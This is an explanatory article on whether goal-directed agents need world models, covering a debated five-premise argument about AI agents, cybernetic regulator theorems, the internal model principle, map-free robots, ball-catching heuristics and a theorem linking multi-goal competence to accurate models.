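# Whether a goal-directed agent needs to understand the real world, and how far artificial agents can match human practical understanding

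## The question and the argument behind it

In artificial intelligence and philosophy, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. People, cats and some machines are agents. There is an old question about how much an agent has to understand about the real world to get things done in it. Defenders of one well-known answer argue that anything that reliably achieves goals must have a model of the world, have goals that concern the world, and be able to act on it. They argue that people do all three, which is how they build roads and power stations and accumulate money and materials, and that an artificial system could do the same. Critics dispute most of the steps in this argument, though they don't all dispute the same one.

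### The basic terms

A wheeled robot that carries parcels from the loading dock of an office building to the desks upstairs is a *goal-directed agent*, a system whose choices of action tend to bring about particular outcomes across varied circumstances. A parcel chute also delivers parcels, but not across varied circumstances. If something blocks the chute, the parcel stays where it is, whereas the robot goes round a trolley left across the corridor and still delivers the parcel.

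The robot's *environment* is everything its actions can affect or its observations can reflect, together with the rules by which all of this changes. It includes the corridors, the lift, the staff who step out of the way and the charge in the robot's own battery. The robot's *policy* is the rule that gives its next action from its history (what it has observed and done so far) and, where stated, its current goal. A policy can be a list of instructions, a trained neural network or anything else that produces an action from these inputs.

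A *world model* is information in an agent that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give this an exact form. They describe an environment by its possible states, the actions available, and a transition function

$$P_{ss'}(a) = P(\text{next state} = s' \mid \text{current state} = s,\ \text{action} = a),$$

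which is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'*. A world model is any approximation to that function with a bound on its error. Suppose that on weekday mornings the call button brings the lift within a minute 70 per cent of the time, and that the robot's stored information puts the figure at 90 per cent. Then its model is off by 0.2 at that point. A floor plan would not count as a world model on this definition, since it shows where the doors are and leaves out what happens when the robot pushes one. Other researchers use the term more loosely, for any internal representation of how things currently stand.

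Some deliveries are hard for any robot, so Richens and colleagues compare an agent with the best possible agent in the same environment. If the best possible robot would get a parcel to the fourth floor within ten minutes 90 per cent of the time, and this one manages 81 per cent, its success rate is a tenth lower than the best possible rate. The *failure rate* is the largest such relative shortfall over all the goals under consideration. A goal can also be a chain of sub-goals, such as collecting the parcel, riding the lift and finding the desk. The *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals an agent must achieve to complete the goal.

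The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. Finding an engineer is the better choice if the repair is difficult, but the repair may be better if engineers are scarce. The robot's score depends only on its chance of achieving one or the other, not on how it works internally, so the scoring doesn't settle whether a competent robot needs a model.

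Writers on this subject often call an agent's representation of the world its *map* and the world itself the *territory*. The two can differ. For example, if builders wall off a corridor overnight and a robot's map still shows it open, the robot will drive up to the new wall.

A map also has to leave things out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. No clean boundary separates her from it, she is made of the same sort of parts, and because she is smaller than it, she cannot store a complete and accurate model of it.

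The delivery robot and every person are in Emmy's position. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from trial and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed make a similar point in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep revising its approximations for as long as it operates.

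### Three relations to the world

Calling an agent "in touch with the real world" can mean at least three things. The agent may represent the world, so that its map matches some part of it. It may have goals about the world, which rank things that happen there. Or it may act on the world, so that its outputs change something there. The delivery robot has all three relations to the same building, which makes them easy to mistake for one. It maps the corridors, its goal ranks the places where a parcel might end up, and its wheels carry the parcel along.

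A chess program can pursue its goal without understanding the real world. It represents a board, the pieces on it and the rules for which positions can follow which. This would be an excellent world model if the board were the whole world. The program's goal also concerns the board, and ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The set of things that a goal ranks is the *domain* of that goal, and here the domain is abstract. For example, whether White can force mate in two from a given position doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever made a chess set.

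The program's moves appear in the physical world only as a changed pattern on a screen, but they still have effects there. A person reading the screen may frown or lose a bet, and the processor warms the room slightly. The program's map includes none of these effects, and they don't count towards its goal.

The three relations also vary independently. Connecting the program to a mechanical arm that lifts wooden pieces increases its ability to act on the world but doesn't change its map or its goal. Adding a database of its human opponents and their habits extends its map to a small part of the territory, but its goal still ranks only positions. If someone unplugs the computer when the program is in a winning position, nothing bad has happened according to the goal's ranking, because no chess position corresponds to a computer without power. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, the program resembles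 Alexei with respect to the board, because it has the complete rules, and Emmy with respect to the room, because it is a small physical part of it.

### The argument in five premises

The argument starts from effective action and ends with machines that do what people do.

1. To act effectively is to bring about chosen outcomes across varied circumstances.
2. This requires a model of how the world responds to one's actions.
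3. It also requires goals that rank actual outcomes, since an agent with purely hypothetical goals has no reason to prefer one act to another.
4. People meet both conditions, and so they build infrastructure and acquire resources.
5. Nothing in what people do here is closed to an artificial system.

The conclusion is only that an artificial agent could model the actual world, have goals about it, and go on to build and acquire things as people do. It does not follow that any existing system does these things, or that every capable system would. Premise 1 already covers the ability to act on the world, because nobody can bring about an outcome without it.

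The premises also call for different kinds of support. The first three concern agents in general, so someone might hope to prove them or to refute them with a single counterexample. Premise 4 concerns one species and its history. Premise 5 concerns what engineers could build, and no theorem about agents in general would establish it.

### Who presses it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, has argued for most of these steps. Several came up in September 2021, when he debated the dangers of AI in a long written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Yudkowsky made his points in reply to particular doubts, not as numbered premises, and he asked readers not to present any one of them as his main idea.

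As an example of effective action, he pointed to a human who gets food in one environment and, when moved to another, gets food there too. Different starting conditions lead to the same result, so something inside the human must in effect be searching for muscle movements that end in food.

Yudkowsky gave a reason for premise 2 when Ngo suggested that minds might run on rules of conduct as naturally as on goals. He replied that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can demand complicated behaviour. A rulebook of the form "if you observe this, do that" would need an unmanageable number of entries to do as well as an agent that models its situation and searches for an action. For example, the delivery robot's twenty doors, each open or shut, can be in more than a million arrangements. A rulebook would need an entry for every arrangement, whereas a robot with a map only needs to record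 whether each door is open and work out a route.

For premise 3, he imagined a listener who proposes plans that do not aim at outcomes scoring high on any measure. He answered that in that case "you lie on the ground randomly twitching", since doing anything more organised would already mean steering towards some results over others. This is persuasive about an agent that ranks nothing, but less obviously right about one that ranks only hypothetical or abstract things. The chess program chooses moves in an organised way, preferring some to others, without ranking any physical outcome. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to explain why that kind of preference is not enough for effective action in the world.

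Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, makes a related argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He has in mind tasks such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and he uses "wanting" in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it keeps producing that outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. He describes the connection as almost tautological. If he is right, premise 3 follows almost automatically from premise 1, but "having a goal" then describes only what a system does and leaves open how it works inside. Soares also grants that chess takes longer planning than some other tasks, and he treats the difference between chess and engineering as a matter of degree.

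Premise 4 rests on a contrast between humans and other animals. Yudkowsky observed that no animal ever evolved a tendency to search for iron ore and burn wood into charcoal for a furnace, although iron claws would presumably be useful to many of them. On his account, natural selection favored human ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and scheming against rivals, and the abilities they used for these tasks turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering, even though natural selection had never favored that directly.

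Ngo, one of the argument's main critics, also provides some of the support for premise 5. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he told Daniel Filan that humans do incredible things because of their intelligence. He thinks that once neural networks use as much computation as a human brain, or as all human brains together, anyone who considers them unlikely to match human generality should give a specific reason.

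### Where the doubts fall

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and few people dispute it directly, though they can still disagree about how varied the circumstances must be. Yudkowsky himself raised the possibility of an AI that designs molecular machines the way a beaver builds dams, with a bundle of specialised abilities and no general capacity to learn new domains. He thought such a system was possible but did not expect it to come about by default.

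The best-known attack on premise 2 comes from robotics. As Richens and colleagues recount, Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps sensing and responding can look at a corridor again whenever it has to, so it does not need a stored picture of it. Engineers have since built capable agents without giving them any explicit model. Richens and colleagues defend the premise with a proof that covers agents competent at a sufficiently wide range of goals.

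Ngo's doubts are mainly about premises 3 and 4. Against premise 3, he thought that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about real-world outcomes. He also proposed a planner that writes plans for described situations, whether or not they are real.

Ngo disputes the inference in premise 4, marked by the words "and so". He told Filan that the environment in which people evolved gave them a comparative advantage in expanding into new areas, gathering resources, hunting and fighting, and that they are much less specialised for mathematical research. If that is why people accumulate things, then having a model of the world and goals about it only partly explains the behaviour, and an artificial agent could have both without the same tendency to acquire things. Ngo also pressed Yudkowsky on culture, since humans who grow up without it are poor at pursuing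 outcomes. Yudkowsky answered that such people fail to develop properly because they lack surroundings that human genes rely on.

Doubts about premise 5 mostly concern particular kinds of machine. In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that adding more layers to networks like GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting model, would not by itself produce a truly general AI. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that later language models mimic what people say instead of working out what to do, and that he considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. He does not think machines in general face this limit, and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

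## When control requires an internal model

According to Premise 2, an agent needs a model of how the world responds to its actions. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, tried to prove a similar claim about systems much simpler than people. These systems, called *regulators* (or *controllers*), hold some quantity steady against disturbances. A thermostat is a regulator, and so is the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood at the right temperature. If even a thermostat needs a model, an agent that builds power stations presumably needs one too.

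### The good regulator theorem

The best-known proof comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They use three variables. *S* is the state of the system, *R* is the regulator's response, and *Z* is the outcome, which depends on *S* and *R* together. They count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure the variation by its entropy:

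$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy is zero if one outcome is certain, and it is 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

For example, suppose the air outside a greenhouse is at 0, 10 or 20 °C each day, with equal probability, and a heater can add 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees. Then *S* is the temperature outside, *R* is the heat added, and *Z* = *S* + *R* is the temperature inside. With the heater off, the temperature inside varies as much as the temperature outside, and the entropy of *Z* is about 1.58 bits. A regulator that adds 20 degrees on cold days, 10 on mild days and none on warm days keeps the greenhouse at 20 °C every day, so the entropy is zero.

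The proof starts by supposing that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes. For example, on mild days it might add either 10 degrees or 20, with equal probability. The greenhouse is then at 20 °C on five days out of six and at 30 °C on the other, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, and the regulator could do this by adding 10 degrees more often, so it wasn't optimal. In any given state, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must therefore lead to the same outcome.

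This still allows randomness that doesn't affect the outcome. If the greenhouse has two identical heaters, the regulator could choose between them at random. Always using the left-hand heater would be simpler and give the same temperatures. Without such random choices, the regulator has exactly one response to each state, so *R* is a function of *S*. In the greenhouse, the function is *R* = 20 − *S*.

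Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest optimal response is a function of the system's state. They called this function a model of the system, and concluded that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it keeps its owner alive and does so efficiently. They conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but only because they are needlessly complicated, like the one with the coin and the two heaters.

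### Why critics call this a weak kind of model

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof lets the regulator see *S* directly. A device that copied its input to its output would therefore count as a model of whatever it copied. A function can also be constant, so if the best response were the same in every state, a jammed lever would count too. The greenhouse regulator needs only a table with three entries, none of them about glass, air or how heaters work.

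The measure of success is also odd, because entropy depends on how much the temperature varies and not on whether it suits the tomatoes. A regulator that adds 40 degrees on cold days, 30 on mild days and 20 on warm days holds the greenhouse at 40 °C, which kills the tomatoes but also gives zero entropy.

Conant and Ashby considered a table-top Chartres Cathedral, subway maps and model sailing boats, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They admitted that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim like theirs true. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial, which seems fair for the mathematics. The claim about brains isn't trivial, but it needs a stronger sense of "model" than the proof provides.

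*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a related theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which limits how much a regulator can gain by observing the system. Compared with the best regulator that observes nothing, the extra reduction in entropy is at most the number of bits of information that the observing regulator has about the system. In the greenhouse, a regulator that never checks the weather can't reduce the 1.58 bits of entropy at all, and one that reduces them to zero must have all 1.58 bits of information about the temperature outside. Good regulation therefore requires information about the current state, but a thermometer also has that information and doesn't predict anything.

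### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth tries to find conditions under which a regulator must contain something worth calling a "model". He gives the regulator some data *X*, such as a barometer reading, instead of the state *S*. He also makes its goal high expected utility instead of low entropy, so that good outcomes count for more than bad ones. If two readings give the same probabilities for *S*, the decision problem is the same, and a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. Its response therefore depends on the data only through P(*S* | *X*).

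This result is still limited, because the regulator behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities and then made a choice, but a table matching readings to responses could behave identically. To rule out the table, Wentworth makes the information arrive in two stages. The regulator receives *X*, stores a summary *M*, and loses access to *X*. It then receives more data, *Y*, which determines its task.

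Suppose a grower looks at the sky and the barometer in the evening and can leave one card for the night worker, who sees neither. Later, someone phones the night worker to say which crop is in the greenhouse. Heating for the night costs *C*, and without it a frost would destroy a crop worth *L*. Heating is worthwhile when the probability of frost is greater than *C*/*L*.

If the greenhouse always holds the same crop, with *C*/*L* = 0.2, the card only has to read "heat" or "don't heat". But if the caller might name any crop, with *C*/*L* anywhere between 0 and 1, an evening with a 30 per cent chance of frost needs a different card from an evening with a 40 per cent chance, because the crop's *C*/*L* might be 0.35. Two evenings with different skies but the same chance of frost can share a card, and they must share one if the grower is to store as little as possible. The grower then has exactly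 one card for each probability of frost, whether the cards show it in numbers or colours.

Wentworth's general proof has the same two halves. It requires the regulator to make optimal decisions, to store information before it knows the task, and to store no more than it needs. The possible tasks must also be varied enough that, for any two different probability distributions over *S*, at least one task has different best responses. Real brains and machines meet these conditions only roughly, since they make mistakes and store information they will never use. The result still explains why a variety of tasks matters so much, because unless the grower knows the crop in advance, the card has to record a belief about *S* rather than just a decision.

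However, the summary *M* is a belief about the state of the world, while premise 2 is about how the world *responds* to actions. The card shows the chance of frost, but the night worker must already know that heating saves tomatoes. Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with many goals concerns this second kind of knowledge.

### Beliefs in the eye of the observer

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop most of these conditions and prove a theorem that covers every good regulator in their setting. They treat an agent and its environment as two coupled, deterministic machines that change step by step. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the agent and environment, once in it, never leave.

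For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 24 °C and on again at 20 °C. Once this cycle is running, the thermostat is "on" only when the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and "off" only when it is between 21 and 24 °C. An observer can therefore interpret each state as a belief that the room's temperature is in the corresponding range.

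Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs that change after each action and sensor reading as a logical reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget things. These beliefs always imply that the situation is good. Conversely, any agent that can be interpreted this way is a good regulator.

The theorem is so general that it even covers doorstops. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and contrast it with the interpretation of a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue. They place many of the simple robots and simulated creatures of artificial life research between these extremes. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

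Their theorem therefore doesn't settle premise 2. If having a model only means that an observer could describe the agent as having one, then the premise is true, but even a doorstop counts as having a model. A more useful question is how much the attributed beliefs change with what happens to the agent.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stricter result about a more definite kind of model. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states informally that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. The same applies to disturbances it has to cancel.

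Let *x* be the difference between a room's temperature and the target, and suppose that it changes at the rate

$$x' = -x + u + d.$$

The term −*x* is the room's own tendency to drift back to the target, *u* is the effect of the heating or cooling, and *d* is a constant outside disturbance, such as sunlight through a window. Let *d* = 1.

A *proportional* controller responds in proportion to the current error. With *u* = −9*x*, the equation becomes *x*′ = −10*x* + 1, and the temperature stops changing at *x* = 0.1. It can't settle at the target, because at *x* = 0 the controller would do nothing and the sunlight would raise the temperature again. More generally, *u* = −*kx* leaves an error of 1/(1 + *k*), which shrinks as *k* grows but never reaches zero.

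An *integral* controller also adds up past errors. Let *u* = −9*x* − *w*, where *w* starts at zero and grows at the rate *w*′ = 16*x*. While the room is too warm, *w* rises and adds more cooling. The system settles only when *x* = 0 and *w* = 1. If the room starts on target, the error rises to about 0.08 and then falls back to zero.

The controller's internal model is *w*. When the error is zero, *w*′ = 0, so *w* stays constant. The disturbance, sunlight, is also constant and obeys the same rule, *d*′ = 0. Because *w* has settled at the same value as *d*, the controller can keep cancelling the sunlight even when the error is zero.

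The controller's internal model has to match the kind of disturbance it faces. If the disturbance grows steadily, as *d* = *t*, then *w* has to grow at the rate 1 to keep up, which requires a permanent error of 1/16. A second integrator would remove this error, because two integrators can reproduce a steady rise. To cancel a disturbance that oscillates at a fixed frequency, the controller needs an internal oscillator with that frequency.

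An engineer who knew that *d* = 1 could avoid the integrator by adding a fixed correction, *u* = −9*x* − 1. This works until the sunlight changes. If *d* rises to 1.2, it leaves an error of 0.02, whereas the integral controller removes the error for any constant *d*. The formal principle concerns this sort of robustness. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear controller can keep regulating when its parameters shift slightly only if it has feedback from the regulated quantity and an internal copy of the dynamics of the outside signals.

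This supports premise 2 better than the good regulator theorem does, since the model is an identifiable part of the controller and removing it worsens performance in a predictable way. But the model is very small. The integrator holds the same value whether the extra warmth comes from sunlight or from a crowd of visitors, and it contains nothing about what would happen if someone closed the blinds. Wonham himself says the principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning and problem-solving open.

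The more abstract versions of the principle also depend on strong assumptions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point to the assumption that a controller runs without input once it is on target. A controller that deals with random noise and is allowed a margin of error violates this, because it has to keep reacting to stay within the margin. They find it even harder to justify the assumption that, when regulation succeeds, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they can still prove that the controller has a model, but it is a model of the whole system, including the controller.

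*The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language explanation of the abstract version, shows a further limit. In the proof, two situations count as different only if they eventually lead the controller to behave differently. So the model contains only the distinctions that affect the controller's own behaviour.

### Robots without maps

Wonham quotes the advice Mark Twain received as an apprentice river pilot to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took nearly the opposite view, that the world is its own best model. He defended it in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) by describing robots that his laboratory had built.

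Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer moved the robot away from obstacles. Another made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places it could see. A higher layer could override a lower one, but no central program gathered the sensor readings into a map or worked out a plan.

One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm moved the hand until the fingers were on either side of a can. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers. The can itself broke the beam, so the arm didn't have to send the hand a message that it had found one.

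Herbert is good evidence that a robot can do a useful task in a messy building without a map of the building. It is weaker evidence that the task requires no knowledge of the world. The designers knew that the object between the robot's fingers would usually be a can, and they built the robot to succeed when it was. The robot might also have taken a vase in the same position. It needed little knowledge of its own because the designers had already chosen its task and used their own knowledge to design it.

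Maja Matarić, working in the same laboratory, built a robot called Toto that could return to places it had visited. She gave it a record of landmarks and how they were connected, spread across its layers instead of stored in one central map. Repeatedly sensing a corridor is enough for a robot to avoid the walls, but not to find its way to a room that is out of sight.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio generalised this point in *Doing without representing?* (1994). They argued that successes like Brooks's come from problems where the agent can sense the relevant facts when it needs them. They called other problems "representation-hungry", including those that involve absent or merely possible things. Planning a bridge is an example, because the bridge does not exist yet.

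### What the governor's arms represent

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar case against internal representations using an older machine. James Watt's governor, from the late 1780s, keeps a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

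Van Gelder imagined a computerised governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. It would carry out these steps in order, using symbols for speed and pressure. Watt's governor has no such steps. Its arms and the engine affect each other continuously, which van Gelder thought could be described better in terms of physics than representations.

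William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. The valve has no direct access to the speed, and the linkage lets it respond to the angle instead. When the engine runs steadily, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2},$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arm and Ω is the spindle's speed of rotation. With half-metre arms, for example, raising Ω from 5 to 6 radians per second raises the angle from about 38 to 57 degrees. Van Gelder had anticipated this objection. He pointed out that the correspondence is exact only when the speed is steady, since the arms take time to move, and that each quantity is always influencing the other.

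Bechtel seems right that the angle stands in for the speed, because the governor regulates the engine only by making the valve depend on the angle. But this doesn't give the governor a *world model* in the sense of premise 2, because the angle reflects how fast the engine is turning and contains no prediction about what will happen if the valve closes. Both philosophers could therefore accept that the governor regulates without a predictive model.

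The governor's simplicity also limits its accuracy, as the internal model principle would suggest. Suppose a mill owner connects more looms to the engine. The engine now needs more steam, so the valve has to stay wider open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly. The engine therefore settles below its old speed, just as the proportional controller settles 0.1 away from its target. In *On Governors* (1868), James Clerk Maxwell called such devices "moderators". He reserved "governor" for machines with an additional mechanism for integral control, which keeps adjusting until the speed is exactly right.

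### Running to catch a ball

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder can reach a high ball in time to catch it without calculating where it will land, even though someone with the right measurements could do that calculation.

Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball starts and ends at the fielder's eye height. It has a constant horizontal speed *v* and stays in the air for a time *T*. At time *t* its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*). For a fielder who is already at the landing point, its horizontal distance is *v*(*T* − *t*). If α is the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, then

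$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac12\,g\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{gt}{2v}.$$

The factor (*T* − *t*) cancels, so tan α rises at a constant rate. If the ball's horizontal speed is 20 metres per second, tan α rises by about 0.245 every second.

If the fielder stands too far back, tan α rises more and more slowly and then falls, because the ball comes down in front. If the fielder stands too far forward, tan α rises faster and faster as the ball goes overhead. So the fielder can run forwards when the rise is slowing and backwards when it is speeding up. A fielder who runs at the constant speed needed to arrive with the ball also sees tan α rise steadily, though at a different rate.

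The rule doesn't require the ball's speed, the strength of gravity or the landing point, and it can work despite air resistance. Tan α is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. As the height falls to zero, tan α can stay above zero only if the distance also falls to zero. A fielder who keeps tan α rising until the ball comes down must therefore be where it lands.

Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996) filmed people running to catch balls and found that they adjusted their speed to keep tan α rising at a nearly constant rate. Someone who had predicted the landing point might run there and wait, but the runners usually didn't. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested this more directly in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009). They changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight so that following the rule and running to a predicted landing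 point would require different movements, and the runners followed the rule.

There is also good evidence that people predict where moving objects will go. In *Does the brain model Newton's laws?* (2001), Joseph McIntyre and colleagues studied astronauts catching a ball in orbit. In weightlessness the ball travelled towards the hand at a constant speed, but the astronauts began their catching movements too early, as if they expected gravity to speed it up. Michael Land and Peter McLeod (2000) recorded the eye movements of cricket batsmen and found that the batsmen look at the place where the ball will bounce before it gets there.

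These findings conflict less than they seem to. A fielder has several seconds and can keep correcting, whereas a batsman has well under a second and has to start the swing before the ball arrives. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Boris Belousov and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a simulated catcher under different conditions. When the catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball, the best strategy looked like the simple rules that psychologists had described. When reaction time was long compared with the flight, the best strategy was to predict the ball's path. The same person could plausibly use both strategies. Catching a ball without consulting a model of moving objects, as people often can, therefore doesn't show that they lack one.

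### When an agent can do without a model

An agent can most easily do without a predictive model if its goal is fixed, because someone else can work out the right responses in advance and build them in. Watt's linkage suits one range of speeds, and the grower with only one crop needs a card with a single instruction. When the goal can change after the agent has gathered its information, ready-made responses are no longer enough. Wentworth's proof shows that even an agent that stores no more information than it needs must then store its probabilities about the situation.

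Constant feedback also helps, as long as it arrives quickly. The proportional controller with *u* = −9*x* keeps the room within 0.1 of its target because it always has the current temperature. If its thermometer readings arrive more than about 0.19 time units late, it keeps correcting errors that no longer exist, and the temperature swings grow. Increasing the response to *u* = −99*x* would reduce the steady error to 0.01, but then a delay of about 0.016 is enough to cause the same growing swings. Engineers can deal with the delay by predicting. Wonham mentions Otto Smith, whose predictive control scheme included an internal model. Similarly, a fielder who loses sight of the ball has to run to where it should land.

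The surroundings also have to stay much as they were when the agent acquired its responses. If a mechanic reconnected the governor's linkage backwards, the valve would open as the engine sped up, and the engine would go faster still. The governor couldn't detect the mistake, because it makes no prediction about what the valve will do. An agent that compares its predictions with what happens can find out that something has changed, although having a model doesn't fully protect it against such changes, as the astronauts' early catches show.

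Tasks meet these conditions to different degrees. Many everyday skills meet them well enough, but large construction projects meet them badly. The engineers of a power station have to choose its foundations years before the foundations bear the building's full weight, on ground that may be unlike the last site, and they can't wait to see whether the building sinks and then correct a poor choice. Premise 2 is much more plausible for this kind of work than for regulators in general.

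## What success at many goals implies about an agent's knowledge

Premise 2 is easier to defend for agents that are good at many different goals. Richens and colleagues proved that any such agent must have a model of how its environment responds to its actions, if the environment meets certain conditions. Their proof gives a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices alone.

### The environment and the goals

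The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state stays fixed over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, though it may need many tries. It sees the current state exactly, and it always chooses the same action when it has the same history and the same goal.

The simplest goals require certain states or actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger. If it may clean the rooms in either order, it has an either-or goal made of two sequences and succeeds by completing one of them. The depth *n* of an either-or goal is the length of its longest sequence, which here is 3.

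The agent must have a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to depth *n*, meaning its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose that when the delivery robot presses the call button in the lobby, the lift is late 30 per cent of the time, meaning that it takes more than a minute to come. To test whether the robot's policy reflects this figure, an experimenter can give it a goal that includes a bet. The robot has to press the button on 100 separate occasions, after betting on how often the lift will be late. If it starts by flashing its lamp, it succeeds only if the lift is late at most *k* times. If it starts by sounding its horn, it succeeds only if the lift is late more than *k* times.

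After betting, the robot can't improve its chances. It can always get back to the lobby eventually, the goal has no deadline, and every press carries the same risk of a late lift. If *N* is the number of presses and *X* is the number of late lifts, the lamp wins with probability

$$\Pr(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{N}{r} P^r (1-P)^{N-r},$$

and the horn wins with the remaining probability. The robot can only choose the likelier bet. When *k* = 29, the lamp wins with probability 0.46 and the horn with probability 0.54, so an optimal robot sounds its horn. When *k* = 30, the lamp wins with probability 0.55, so it flashes its lamp. An experimenter who tries *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on will see the robot switch at 30, and can estimate *P* as 30/100. Doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

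This works even for a bad robot. With δ = 0.9, the robot may choose the worse bet as long as that bet has at least a tenth of the better bet's chance of winning. At *k* = 23 the lamp wins with probability 0.08, which is less than a tenth of the horn's 0.92, so the robot has to sound its horn. At *k* = 36 the probabilities are reversed, so it has to flash its lamp. It must therefore first choose the lamp at some *k* from 24 to 36, and the experimenter's estimate will be wrong by at most 0.06.

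The bets reveal so much because the presses are repeated. Suppose the robot's stored figure for late lifts is 25 per cent instead of 30. With ten presses, it would flash its lamp at *k* = 2 and win 38 per cent of the time, whereas the horn would have won 62 per cent of the time. Its failure rate would be 0.38. With 100 presses, it would flash its lamp at *k* = 25 and win 16 per cent of the time instead of 84, a failure rate of 0.81. The same error in the model raises the failure rate more as the goals get deeper, so an agent that does well at deep goals can't have a large error in its model.

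### How accurate the model must be

Each press adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the button in the lobby and one for what the lift does next. The opening signal adds one more, so a goal with *N* presses has depth *n* = 2*N* + 1. Let *P̂* be the estimate that the experimenter reads from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

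For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 101, which means fifty presses, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must have a model accurate to within about 0.075. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound is about 0.22. Deeper goals can make up for the higher failure rate, and at *n* = 901 the bound for a failure rate of 0.9 is also about 0.075. Any failure rate below 1 therefore implies an accurate model if the goals are deep enough.

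The formula often overstates the possible error, because it has to hold for every probability and failure rate. With 100 presses and δ = 0.9, it gives a maximum error of 0.145 for the lift, although the true error can't exceed 0.06. Richens and colleagues proved that the error shrinks faster when the failure rate is small and the goals are deep, roughly in proportion to δ/√*n* plus a term proportional to 1/*n*.

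For a rare event, however, the bound can be larger than the event's probability. When *P* = 0.01, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.015, so the agent's model may treat the event as impossible. Suppose the lift jams on 1 per cent of presses and an engineer always frees it. The probability of no jams in fifty presses is 0.61, so even an optimal robot bets on no jams, just as it would if the lift could not jam. The best bet differs between the two cases only when there are at least 69 presses. A good record on moderately deep goals is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows about unlikely accidents.

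### Agents that look only one step ahead

When *n* = 1, the bound gives no information. Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that agents concerned only with the next step don't need a model of this kind, so this limit isn't due to a weakness in the proof.

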